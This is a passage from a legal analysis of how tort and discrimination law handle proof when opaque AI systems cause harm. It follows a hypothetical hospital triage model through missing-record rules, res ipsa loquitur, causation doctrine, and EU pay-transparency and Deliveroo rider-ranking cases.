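English law reached a similar position in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim over a man who had worked on the company's ferries and lost some of his hearing. The company had a duty to measure the noise in its workplaces but never did, and the trial judge dismissed the claim because there was no proof that the noise had been excessive. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Longmore, relying on *Armory*, said that a defendant whose breach of duty makes relevant evidence hard or impossible to obtain risks adverse findings. He said a court should judge the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically".

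The *Keefe* approach affects how a judge weighs evidence but does not formally move the burden of persuasion. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another hearing-loss case, the Court of Appeal held that the approach does not apply automatically. The trial judge had an engineer's report on the likely noise levels and was entitled to rely on it in rejecting the claim.

Section 630h of the German Civil Code contains a rule of this sort. If a hospital or doctor fails to record a medically necessary and significant measure in the patient's file, the court presumes that nobody took that measure. The presumption also applies if the file goes missing during the ten years the provider must keep it. The provider can rebut the presumption by persuading the court that the measure was taken, and staff testimony can be enough.

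Under Section 630h, the court may also presume that a doctor's failure to carry out a medically necessary test, such as an X-ray, caused the patient's injury. The patient must first show that the test would probably have revealed something that called for action, and that ignoring it would have been a gross error. Neither provision requires intent.

### Harm to the power of proof

The cases about missing records suggest that a defendant can injure someone in two ways, physically and by damaging the evidence. Justice Rand of the Supreme Court of Canada made this argument in *Cook v Lewis* (1951). Two hunters on Vancouver Island had fired at almost the same moment, and pellets from one of the guns hit Lewis in the face. The jury could not decide which hunter had shot him. Rand reasoned that a negligent hunter in this situation had endangered Lewis and had also, by firing when he did, "destroyed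 the victim's power of proof". He concluded that the burden should move to the wrongdoer to clear himself.

In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), the Israeli legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein developed a general theory of evidential damage, meaning harm to a person's ability to prove a claim, as distinct from the injury the claim is about. A legal claim has value, and someone who wrongfully makes it unprovable takes that value away. Negligence is enough for liability, so the theory covers more than American spoliation law does.

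Porat and Stein propose that a court either shift the burden of persuasion on the issue the missing evidence would have settled or award damages for the loss of the evidence. Suppose an injury is worth $500,000 and the missing evidence had a 40% chance of proving the claim. If the court shifts the burden and the defendant cannot meet it, the claimant gets the full $500,000, whereas damages for the lost chance of proving the claim would be $200,000.

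Someone has to estimate that 40%, though, without the evidence that would help. The theory also requires a wrong, and a person who throws away old receipts has not wronged everyone who might later have wanted them. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to protect the evidence, or at least that the evidence is missing because of a breach of some other duty, as in *Haft*.

### An explanation that never existed

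As far as anyone can tell, the reason for the patient's low rating never existed in a form that a person could read, so the hospital that sent her home did not destroy or hide it. This weakens an argument she might make, that the hospital destroyed her ability to prove her case by adopting a model that nobody can explain.

The American argument for an adverse inference fails here. A person who shreds a document usually knows what is in it, but the hospital chose its model before this patient arrived, without knowing how the model would rate her. The lack of an explanation is therefore not evidence that the true explanation would be unfavorable to the hospital.

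Bathaee's objection that the defendant faces the same black box does less to help the hospital, because ignorance does not excuse a defendant who had a duty to find out or to have someone watching. The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company did not know how loud its ferries were, but it lost the benefit of the doubt because it should have measured the noise. The owners of the Lone Palm Hotel did not know how the father and son had drowned, but they lost it too because they should have provided a lifeguard.

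Courts are much less willing to shift the burden when the defendant did not create the uncertainty. In *Snell v Farrell* (1990), a surgeon went ahead with a cataract operation despite signs of bleeding behind the patient's eye, and she lost her sight in that eye. Medical experts could not say for certain whether the operation had caused the loss. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to reverse the burden of proof. The uncertainty came from a gap in medical knowledge, unlike in *Cook*, where the hunters' own wrong had destroyed the means of proof. The patient still won, because a judge may infer causation from fairly slight evidence when the defendant is better placed to know the facts.

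Inherent opacity resembles the gap in *Snell* because it comes from the limits of what anyone knows about large models. The patient can reply that the hospital, unlike the surgeon, chose to use something nobody understands. Without the model, a nurse would have assessed her, and her lawyer could have asked the nurse in court what led to the decision. The hospital's purchase of the model therefore left her with less evidence than she would otherwise have had.

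She may not have lost much. A nurse may not remember one patient among hundreds, and people often give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. A saved model has some advantages over a nurse's memory as evidence, because an expert can run it again with the same symptoms, then change the patient's age or blood pressure and see whether the rating changes. But this works only if someone has kept the right version of the model and the data that went into it.

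The patient's reply also depends on whether choosing an opaque model breaches any duty. If two models are equally accurate and people can follow the reasoning of only one, a hospital that buys the other without a good reason may be careless, particularly if its staff need the reasoning to spot mistakes. A breach is harder to show when the opaque model is more accurate. If it misses 20 of every 1,000 heart attacks and the interpretable model misses 30, choosing the interpretable one would preserve better evidence for lawsuits but miss ten more heart attacks per 1,000. A court seems unlikely to call the hospital negligent for choosing the opaque model in that case.

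Statutes do not clearly impose the duty either. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. It also entitles people affected by some decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither provision expressly requires an account of the model's internal workings, and the Act does not ban models that lack one.

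Even if buying the opaque model were a breach, the comparison with *Keefe* would be imperfect. Measuring the noise on the ferries would not have changed it, so the missing measurements would have recorded the noise that harmed the worker. An interpretable triage model would have been a different model. It would have explained its own rating, which might have been high, but not the rating the patient actually got. Her better argument would be that the hospital should have used a safer model. That is an ordinary negligence claim, and she would need evidence that the other model would have done better for patients like her.

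German medical law sensibly ties the presumption in section 630h to a failure to record what the staff did and found. Doctors do not have to document every thought behind a diagnosis, and courts do not presume negligence because a doctor's intuition is hard to put into words. A similar rule for AI would attach consequences to missing records of the system's inputs and outputs and of what people did next.

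### How far a duty to keep logs goes

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a duty it called "logging by design". Producers would have to equip a technology to record how it operates if that information is typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks caused harm. The duty would depend on technical feasibility, cost, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information, and the effect on other people's rights, including their privacy.

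The group also proposed that if the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court should presume the fact that the logs were meant to help prove, unless the defendant rebutted it. An operator who had to pay because the producer had built in no logging could recover the money from the producer. This proposal is a better fit than a general reversal of the burden, because a missing log affects only the issue it would have clarified. It also accounts for the fact that the deployer may not control what a system records.

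The AI Act adopted the logging duty without the remedy. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so an EU hospital with a triage model would be covered. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for systems in this category until as late as December 2027.

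As a source of evidence, the duty has several gaps:

- **Content:** Article 12 requires logs that help people to identify risks and monitor the system. Except for remote biometric identification, it does not list what a log must contain, so a compliant log might omit some of the inputs needed to rerun the model.
- **Time:** injured people often have about three years to sue. A hospital could lawfully delete its logs after six months, unless other law, such as the rules on medical records, requires it to keep them longer.
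- **Control:** if the developer runs the model on its own servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep.
- **Consequence:** a deployer that breaks the rule risks a fine, but the Act does not state what a court should presume in a claim for compensation.

National law has to fill the last gap, and American law shows why a duty to keep logs may not be enough. The drafters of Rule 37(e) warned in their note that a statutory duty to keep records does not necessarily amount to a duty to preserve them for a particular lawsuit. The Judicature article suggests that breaking such a duty could still matter in two ways. If the party knew of the duty and usually complied with it, a lapse may point to intent. And if the statute exists to protect people like the claimant, a court may find it reasonably foreseeable that an injured person would sue.

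According to the article, a party can also have control of records held elsewhere if it has a contractual right to obtain them. A hospital that negotiated access to its developer's logs might therefore have to make sure the developer preserves them, while a hospital without that right would not, which would reward careless contracting. A court could avoid this by asking whether a reasonable hospital would have bought a patient-safety system without securing access to its records.

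A log can also be unreliable. In 2021 the German Federal Court of Justice considered an eye doctor's electronic records, made with software that left no trace of later changes. It held that such a record does not in itself indicate that the doctor took the measures entered there. By the same reasoning, a triage log that the hospital or the developer could edit without leaving a trace should carry little weight in the hospital's favour.

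### The hospital's missing records

The table gives the likely result for the patient depending on which evidence is missing. American, English and German law differ, so the last column names the rule that would matter most.

| What is missing | Why it is missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Log of staff overrides | The hospital deleted it after she complained, to keep it from her | Under Rule 37(e), the court may presume that it would have hurt the hospital |
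| Inputs and score from her visit | Routine deletion after seven months, before anyone expected a claim | Probably no sanction under Rule 37(e) |
| Any record that the nurse checked the rating | The nurse wrote nothing down | Under section 630h, if the check was medically necessary and significant, the court presumes that it did not happen |
| Error rate among the hospital's own patients | The hospital never monitored the model | Under *Keefe*, if the hospital had a duty to monitor, the court views her evidence benevolently |
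| The reason for the rating | Nobody ever knew it | No inference from its absence alone |

The comparison with *Keefe* works best for the error rate. The hospital could have counted how many patients with low ratings returned with serious illness, just as the ferry company could have measured the noise. A duty to count them could come from the AI Act, which requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, or from ordinary negligence law. In England, the National Health Service standard DCB0160 already requires health organisations to assess the clinical risks of the software they deploy and to keep a hazard log.

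Under *Keefe*, a benevolent court might accept modest evidence that the model often underrated patients with her symptoms, such as a study from another hospital or complaints from staff. She would still need some such evidence, and she would still have to connect the hospital's failure to monitor with her injury. *Haft* would help her more with that connection, but only if a court agreed that the lack of monitoring had made causation practically impossible to prove. If someone had kept her inputs and a copy of the model, it might be possible to test what an adjusted system would have done, and *Haft* would then help her less.

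Rules like these also affect what a hospital chooses to record. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. It may likewise discourage a hospital from keeping records if they can only be used against it. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Mt. Clemens* by making sure that an employer with no records did no better than one that had kept them.

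The most useful missing record for this patient may be an electrocardiogram, a quick test of the heart's electrical activity, rather than a record from the model. Someone who comes to an emergency department with chest pain ordinarily needs this test. Suppose the low rating meant that nobody gave her one. Under Germany's rule about tests that nobody carried out, if the electrocardiogram would probably have shown a problem, and ignoring that problem would have been a gross error, the court would presume that the missing test caused her injury, and she would not have to explain the rating.

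## Inferring fault from control and malfunction

Claimants who rely on missing records can point to something the defendant did or failed to do about the evidence, but others have only the accident. Res ipsa loquitur allows a court to treat the accident as evidence of negligence, and American product liability law has a similar rule for products that malfunction. Both could help a person injured by an AI system, because neither requires anyone to explain what went wrong inside it. But both depend on how often accidents of that kind result from carelessness, and a system's opacity is not in itself evidence that they often do.

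### The warehouse and the operating theatre

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking in the street. He could not say why it fell, and the trial court dismissed his claim because he had no evidence of negligence. The Court of Exchequer reversed. Chief Baron Pollock said that in some cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) takes this passage as the starting point for a rule about robots.

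Pollock reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. He also reasoned that the owner could call his own staff to explain what had happened, while a passer-by could hardly be expected to find witnesses inside the building.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) relied much more on the second reason. Joseph Ybarra went into a California hospital to have his appendix removed and woke up with a pain near his right shoulder, which got worse until he could not lift the arm properly. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say who had injured him or how. He sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner, who objected that none of them had controlled everything that happened to him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had charge of him while he was unconscious could be required to explain their conduct. Otherwise, the court reasoned,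 a patient could recover damages only if the staff chose to reveal who was at fault.

At the second trial, the staff testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found against all the defendants anyway, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1949. A nurse could therefore be held liable even if the nurse had done nothing wrong and did not know who had.

The patient whom the hospital sent home has a similar problem, because she cannot tell whether the developer, the hospital or the supplier of its record system was at fault. Pressing all three to explain might reveal useful facts, such as a software update that stopped the model from receiving her blood pressure. But *Ybarra* makes most sense if at least one defendant knows what happened. If the low rating came from a pattern in the training data that no one has noticed, every defendant could answer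 honestly and she would still have no explanation.

### What control shows

The traditional test for res ipsa loquitur requires that something under the defendant's "exclusive control" caused the injury. Ramakrishnan associates this test with section 328D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), one of the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, which American judges often consult. Section 328D is a little looser. It requires evidence that sufficiently rules out other responsible causes, and exclusive control is one way to provide it.

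Section 17 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, drops control from the test. The test is now whether accidents of this kind "ordinarily" result from negligence by a class of people or firms that includes the defendant.

The two tests can point to different defendants. Suppose the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home from the showroom, and the car hits a pedestrian. The driver had exclusive control of the car, but the failure of new brakes is more likely to be due to carelessness at the factory.

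A hospital is often in the driver's position. It decides when to use the triage model and on whom, so a court that looked only at control might infer that the hospital was negligent when the more likely cause was poor training data. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers, neither party has exclusive control, and the inference fails against both. Section 17 avoids these results, but it requires the patient to know something about what usually causes bad ratings.

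### Products that malfunction

Product liability law has its own version of the inference. Under the Restatement (Third) on products, a court may infer a defect without knowing what it was if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of something else, such as wear or misuse after the sale. A new kettle that explodes the first time someone boils water in it would qualify. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a comparable presumption for an "obvious malfunction".

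The same inference can apply to software. In 2013 a federal court in California considered a claim that a Toyota Camry had accelerated by itself. Toyota asked for judgment because the plaintiff could not identify a precise software defect, and argued that the driver must have pressed the wrong pedal. The driver had testified that she was braking. The court held that a jury could reasonably believe her given the other evidence, much of it from experts, and let the claim proceed. That same month, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in a case over another Camry.

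Casey concludes from the Toyota litigation that claimants do not need a thorough review of the code. The Oklahoma case supports this less than it seems to. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code at length and described faults that could leave the throttle open. He could not prove that one of them had occurred in that crash, so the jury had to infer it, but without his work the jury might have had much less evidence for that inference.

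A triage model also differs from a runaway car because its failures can be part of normal operation. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era*, expect gaps in liability when a black-box system injures a patient while working as designed. If a model's published tests show that it misses 20 of every 1,000 heart attacks, another miss is not obviously a malfunction.

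### How likely is carelessness?

The word "ordinarily" in section 17 implies a calculation. Suppose that 10% of hospitals using triage models deploy them carelessly, and that every hospital uses its model equally often. A carelessly deployed model seriously harms a patient in 5 of every 1,000 uses. With careful deployment, the rate is 0.5 per 1,000 in the first version of the example and 1 per 1,000 in the second. The table shows the results over 100,000 uses.

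| | Careful rate 0.5 per 1,000 | Careful rate 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in 10,000 careless uses | 50 | 50 |
| Harms in 90,000 careful uses | 45 | 90 |
| Share of harms at careless hospitals | 50 of 95, about 53% | 50 of 140, about 36% |

If a court knows only that a patient suffered harm, it should think carelessness slightly more likely than not in the first version and fairly unlikely in the second. Careless hospitals are far more dangerous in both versions, but careful hospitals are so much more common that even their low failure rate produces many accidents. With nine careful hospitals for every careless one, the failure rate of careless hospitals must be more than nine times that of careful ones before a court can infer that carelessness is more likely than not. It is ten times as high in the first version and five times as high in the second.

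Suppose that 60% of the models are opaque, and that careless and careful hospitals are equally likely to use one. In the first version, opaque models account for 30 of the 50 careless harms and 27 of the 45 careful ones. The chance of carelessness after a harm from an opaque model is 30 out of 57, which is still 53%. In the second version, the chance also stays at 36%, so learning that the model was opaque should not change the court's estimate in either version.

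That changes only if opacity is correlated with carelessness. If 90% of careless hospitals use opaque models but only 60% of careful ones do, the chance of carelessness rises from 53% to about 63% in the first version, and from 36% to about 45% in the second. This could happen if careless buyers don't ask how a product works. But careful hospitals might instead choose opaque models more often because those models had done better in tests. If 90% of careful hospitals and 60% of careless ones use opaque models, the chance in the first version falls to about 43%.

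Opacity can also leave the court with nothing better than these averages. If experts could read the model's reasoning, they might find a gross error that careful testing would have caught, or a sensible response to misleading symptoms. Either finding would move the estimate far from 53%. Without such a finding, the burden of persuasion may well decide the case. Opacity is therefore a reason to think hard about who should bear that burden, but it is not evidence against the hospital.

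A judge will not have figures as neat as these. The judges in *Byrne* could rely on common knowledge of how warehouses work, but few people have a similar sense of how often a carefully deployed triage model fails. A claimant would probably need an expert to estimate that rate, or test results from other hospitals.

### Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule within the law of negligence. He focuses mainly on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Product liability would not cover all the harm these models can cause, since a company can do damage with a model it uses internally and never sells.

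The inference of fault arises when the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. Proof of such behaviour would satisfy the claimant's burden of production on breach, so she could reach the jury, and win, without expert testimony on what the developer should have done differently. She would still have to prove her injury and its cause.

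He offers two main ways to define a malfunction more exactly. The first covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a person had done it. This works well for an AI agent that defrauds a customer. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear, concrete safety expectation of the model's user or of third parties. He also mentions a test based on the developer's intentions for the model, and suggests that courts could leave the term undefined at first, much as American courts once did with "defect".

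Neither definition is likely to help the triage patient. Rating someone as low risk is not a crime, and nobody can reasonably expect a triage model to catch every heart attack. Ramakrishnan draws a similar line between a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information and one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. He thinks liability for every plausible mistake, regardless of fault, would discourage developers from offering useful diagnostic tools. The patient's position would be stronger if the model had rated her as low risk despite vital signs that would have alarmed any nurse.

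He finds the control test of little use because a developer shapes its model's behaviour whether it is careful or negligent, so control does not help distinguish the two. He prefers the approach of section 17, made more specific by adding the idea of a malfunction. He thinks an egregious malfunction suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

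This seems right for behaviour that testing would readily expose, but less convincing for rare failures of widely used models. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and behaves appallingly in one of every 10 million, it will do so ten times a day, yet even a very careful developer might not have found the problem before release. The inference of carelessness therefore depends on how often such outputs occur and how easily the developer could have found them, as well as on how bad a single output was.

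Ramakrishnan considers whether the doctrine should create a permissive inference of negligence or, in a stronger version, move the burden of persuasion on breach to the defendant. He favours at least the inference and expects it to solve much of the problem.

The stronger version carries a greater risk of error. Suppose a court reversed the burden in the triage example, where carelessness is 36% likely, and no hospital could produce further evidence. Of the 140 hospitals held liable, 90 would have been careful. A careful hospital with good records could avoid liability, so the risk of error depends heavily on whether careful defendants can prove their care.

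One argument for the weaker version is the expense of proving negligence. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious malfunctions could usually find evidence of negligence if they kept looking. But the prospect of an expensive search lowers settlements and may deter people from suing. Independent experts can also be hard to hire, because many of them used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in those companies, or depend on them for access to models.

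One objection is that claimants who don't have to prove a specific lapse have less reason to expose what companies did. Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to burden an injured person in order to inform the public, and that claimants still have a reason to investigate because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges both that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the chatbot's release over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly.

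### Courts and the human brain

Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that opacity has led many tort scholars to conclude that proving negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible. Casey thinks these scholars misunderstand what courts do. Driving is among the most complicated things that most adults do, and nobody can trace a driver's decision to turn or brake through the brain. Courts instead ask whether the driver ran a red light or was speeding, and the law supplies rules of thumb such as traffic codes and driving tests. Casey sees no reason why courts could not judge a robot by its behaviour too, with the help of performance measures and safety tests.

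Ramakrishnan cites this comparison and extends it to organisations. When someone sues a car manufacturer, courts look at its policies, its decisions about when to release a model, and the fatality rate of its cars. When someone sues an employer for hiring or supervising a worker badly, courts look at accident rates and staff training. They can do this without a theory of the mind or access to a neural network.

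Casey also had some evidence from practice. California recorded 120 accidents involving automated vehicles between January 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the automated system was in control. None of the 86 went to trial or led to a serious dispute about fault. The vehicles had recorded their own movements and those of the traffic around them, so investigators could see who had done what.

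The argument works well against the idea that opacity makes negligence law unusable, but it applies less well to medical software. A vehicle's log shows whether it crossed a line or hit something, and traffic law determines who should have given way. A triage log might show only a score of 12 out of 100, with no accepted rule about what the score should have been. Driving tests also work because someone who can park and merge one day can generally do it the next, whereas a medical model may do well on thousands of test patients and then fail badly on a group that the test left out.

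The law also treats a nurse and a model differently. If a nurse carelessly sends a patient home, the nurse's own behaviour is the breach, and the hospital usually has to pay for its employee's negligence. The patient does not have to show that the hospital hired or trained the nurse badly. A model cannot be negligent, so when it makes the same mistake, the patient has to find a lapse by the people who built, bought or supervised it, which often happened months earlier. She then has to connect that lapse to the model's rating of her, and comparing the model with a human brain does not help her do that.

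### From the lapse to the harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made this connection central to his criticism of negligence law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, he writes that a claimant must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law, not building or deploying the system does not count as one. The claimant may have trouble naming anything else. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that even the leading labs do not really know how to build safe systems.

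Ramakrishnan gives an example of the causal difficulty in Weil's argument. A developer carelessly skips some safety tests, and its model gives advice that injures someone. Like the triage patient, the injured person must prove that the tests would have prevented the harm, but nobody can trace the causal chain through the model to check. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability.

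The triage example shows how a claim can fail at this point. Suppose the patient proves that the hospital never tested the model on its own patients, and experts agree that testing would have reduced the harm rate from 5 to 3 per 1,000. Testing would have prevented two of every five injuries, so there is a 40% chance that it would have prevented hers. She therefore loses on the ordinary standard, even though the hospital was careless and its carelessness injured many people.

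The 53% estimate also leaves out causation. Of the 50 harms at careless hospitals in that example, 5 would have happened even with proper care, because careful hospitals have some failures too. Carelessness therefore caused 45 of the 95 harms, or about 47%. A court that takes the issues one at a time would find that the hospital was more likely than not careless (53%), and then that the carelessness probably caused the harm (90%). It would hold the hospital liable even though the probability that carelessness caused this patient's injury is only about 47%.

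Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts have faced this difficulty before and have often relaxed the proof they require. When a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, for example, the injured person can rarely prove that they would have read and obeyed the warning. Many American courts apply a "heeding presumption", which lets the claimant reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that a warning would have made a difference.

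*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) went further. A naval hospital prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz double the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted the prescription was negligent. Her husband, who continued the case after her death, had expert evidence that the drug caused the disease, but it was much harder to show that she would have stayed healthy on the correct dose.

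Judge Guido Calabresi held that this gap did not defeat the claim. If an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. The negligent party can then offer evidence that it did not. This rule did not require anyone to trace how the extra dose acted in the patient's body. The effect of a missing test on a model is similarly impossible to trace.

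Courts have sometimes accepted weaker proof of causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a missing sailor, who had last been seen more than five hours before the captain learned he was gone. Nobody could show that a search would have found the man alive, but the appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages. Ramakrishnan also notes that juries usually give a single verdict without separate findings on breach and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence that it caused the harm.

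His reply shows that Weil's difficulty need not defeat the claim, but the claimant still has a good deal to prove. Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's version of the rule may be especially favourable to plaintiffs. The rule also presupposes an act that the court already considers negligent. If the patient has only inferred from a bad rating that someone must have been careless, she cannot say which risk the carelessness increased. Under the heeding presumption, a court might presume that the hospital would have acted on a bad test result, but it would still need some reason to think that the test would have produced one.

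In some cases that reason is easy to find. Duffourc and Gerke describe a system for triaging pneumonia patients that classified people with asthma as low risk. Asthma patients in its training records had done well because hospitals had given them more intensive care, so the system associated asthma with good outcomes. Suppose a hospital used such a model without testing it and sent home an asthma patient, who then died. Comparing the ratings of patients with and without asthma would have revealed the problem. The patient's family could show how the failure to test led to the death without knowing anything else about how the model worked.

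For the patient with chest pain, the best evidence might be the test that the hospital failed to run. If someone has kept the model as it was on the night of her visit, experts can run that test now. If it shows that the model often underrated patients with her symptoms, she has most of the evidence she needs to show causation. If it doesn't, the hospital can argue that testing earlier would have changed nothing.

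## Opaque decisions in discrimination law

The patient in the triage case could win without learning why the model rated her as low risk, if she can prove that the hospital was careless and that this injured her. People who complain of discrimination often lack that option, because the reason for a decision is what makes it unlawful. Beale points out in *Proving Discrimination*, a paper on EU law, that usually only the decision-maker knows the reason, and that even the decision-maker may be unaware of it. Opacity is therefore a greater obstacle to claimants here than in negligence. In discrimination cases, the EU's highest court has treated opacity itself as a ground for shifting the burden of proof.

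### Danfoss

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements based mainly on flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their total pay but not which criteria the company had applied to them or how much each was worth, so a woman who earned less than a man doing the same work could not find out why.

Her union took the company to a labour arbitration board on behalf of two women and showed that men in their grades earned more on average. The union lost in 1985 because the figures covered too few people. It then brought a second claim using pay data for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average. The board asked the European Court of Justice who had to prove what.

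The Court's judgment in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*, puts the burden on the employer to prove that its pay practice does not discriminate, on two conditions:

1. The pay system totally lacks transparency.
2. A female worker shows, across a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less than men on average.

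The Court relied on the EU's equal pay directive, which required member states to provide effective means of enforcing equal pay. Under a system like Danfoss's, women could compare only average pay, so they would have no effective way to enforce their right if a gap in the averages did not shift the burden of proof. The Court also expected the burden to make the pay system transparent, since an employer could meet it only by explaining how it had applied its criteria.

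Opacity mattered less in *Danfoss* than the two conditions suggest. In *Enderby* (1993), which Beale discusses alongside it, speech therapists, most of them women, earned less than mostly male groups of pharmacists and clinical psychologists. Their pay came from collective bargaining rather than a hidden formula, yet the Court held that significant statistics were enough to make the employer justify the gap. A disparity can therefore shift the burden of proof without opacity. In *Danfoss*, opacity meant that the women did not have to identify which supplements had caused the gap. The same exemption would help someone challenging a hiring model, who could point to the gap in results without identifying which input produced it.

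The Court also accepted that an employer could justify extra pay for training, or for willingness to work at varying times and places, by showing that these mattered for the particular job. Extra pay for length of service needed no special justification. But "flexibility" at Danfoss could also mean a manager's overall judgement of someone's work, including their enthusiasm and initiative. If women systematically got less on that basis, the Court held, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A hiring model's overall "match score" is more like this judgement than like a training supplement, so an employer might find it hard to defend a gap between men's and women's scores.

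The workers didn't know how the Danish supplements were decided, but Danfoss's managers had awarded them and could presumably explain how. Moving the burden made the company reveal what it knew. An employer whose model nobody can understand has no such explanation to give, and would have to defend itself in another way, perhaps by showing that the gap disappears among equally experienced candidates.

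### When an employer refuses to explain

Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice to a German company that wanted an experienced software developer. It rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person who got the job.

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Meister had no right to this information. But a court could count a refusal to provide any information among the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise and had twice declined to interview her. In a passage that Beale quotes, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had warned that an employer who keeps all the evidence can make its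 decisions "virtually unchallengeable".

Meister faced as much opacity as the women at Danfoss, but she had no statistics, and the Court did not shift the burden for opacity alone. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013. An outsider applying for one job is unlikely to be able to gather statistics like the Danish union's. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, argues that unions are better placed than individual workers to challenge algorithmic management, partly because opacity makes workers less likely to notice discrimination.

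EU legislators have since gone further on pay. The Pay Transparency Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2023) keeps the usual rule that a worker must first establish facts suggesting discrimination. But under Article 18(2), an employer that has not carried out its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not shown a pay gap. This applies, for example, when an employer has refused to give workers pay information they asked for. The only exception is if the employer proves that its breach was manifestly unintentional and minor.

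The directive's preamble traces this rule to *Danfoss*, which it describes as shifting the burden of proof even where the worker has shown no prima facie case, meaning no initial evidence of discrimination. That reads *Danfoss* generously, because the Danish women had to show a pay gap across a fairly large group. Article 18(2) requires a breach of duty instead. The employer loses the benefit of the doubt because it withheld evidence that the law required it to provide, much as the ferry company in *Keefe* did when it failed to measure the noise.

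The rule is not yet in force in most of the EU. Member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law, but in September Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

An Italian court has applied the ordinary EU rule to an algorithm. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, let riders in Italy book their shifts through an app. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, describes how the system worked until the company dropped it in November 2020:

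1. The software forecast how many riders it would need each week and created a matching number of slots.
2. It opened booking at 11 a.m. to the riders with the highest scores, at 3 p.m. to the next group and at 5 p.m. to everyone else. Late groups could choose only from what was left.
3. A rider's score depended partly on "reliability", which fell when the rider booked a slot and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start.
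4. The score also depended on "participation", meaning how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

Riders lost points if they missed a slot without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. Three local unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike, as well as those who were ill or had to look after a child. A striker could protect their score by cancelling in time, but someone else could then take the slot, which would undermine the strike.

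The Bologna court treated union activity as a form of "belief", which Italian equality law protects, so it could apply Article 28 of Legislative Decree 150/2011. Under that article, once a claimant provides facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The facts may include statistics, but the unions did not need any because they had established how the ranking treated a missed slot, and that rule itself disadvantaged strikers.

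Deliveroo objected that the unions had not proved that any rider had lost access to work by striking. The judge considered a potential disadvantage sufficient. This fits the Court of Justice's decision in *Feryn*, which required no identifiable victim where a Belgian employer had said publicly that it would not recruit Moroccans.

The company also failed to explain and prove how its algorithm calculated the scores. The judge observed that this made a closer examination impossible. Because Deliveroo now had the burden of proof, this failure counted against it. The evidence showed that the system excused some absences, such as those caused by a work accident or a fault in the app. The judge concluded that the platform could consider riders' reasons when Deliveroo wanted it to, and that treating all other absences alike was a deliberate choice. She ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000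 and to publish the decision.

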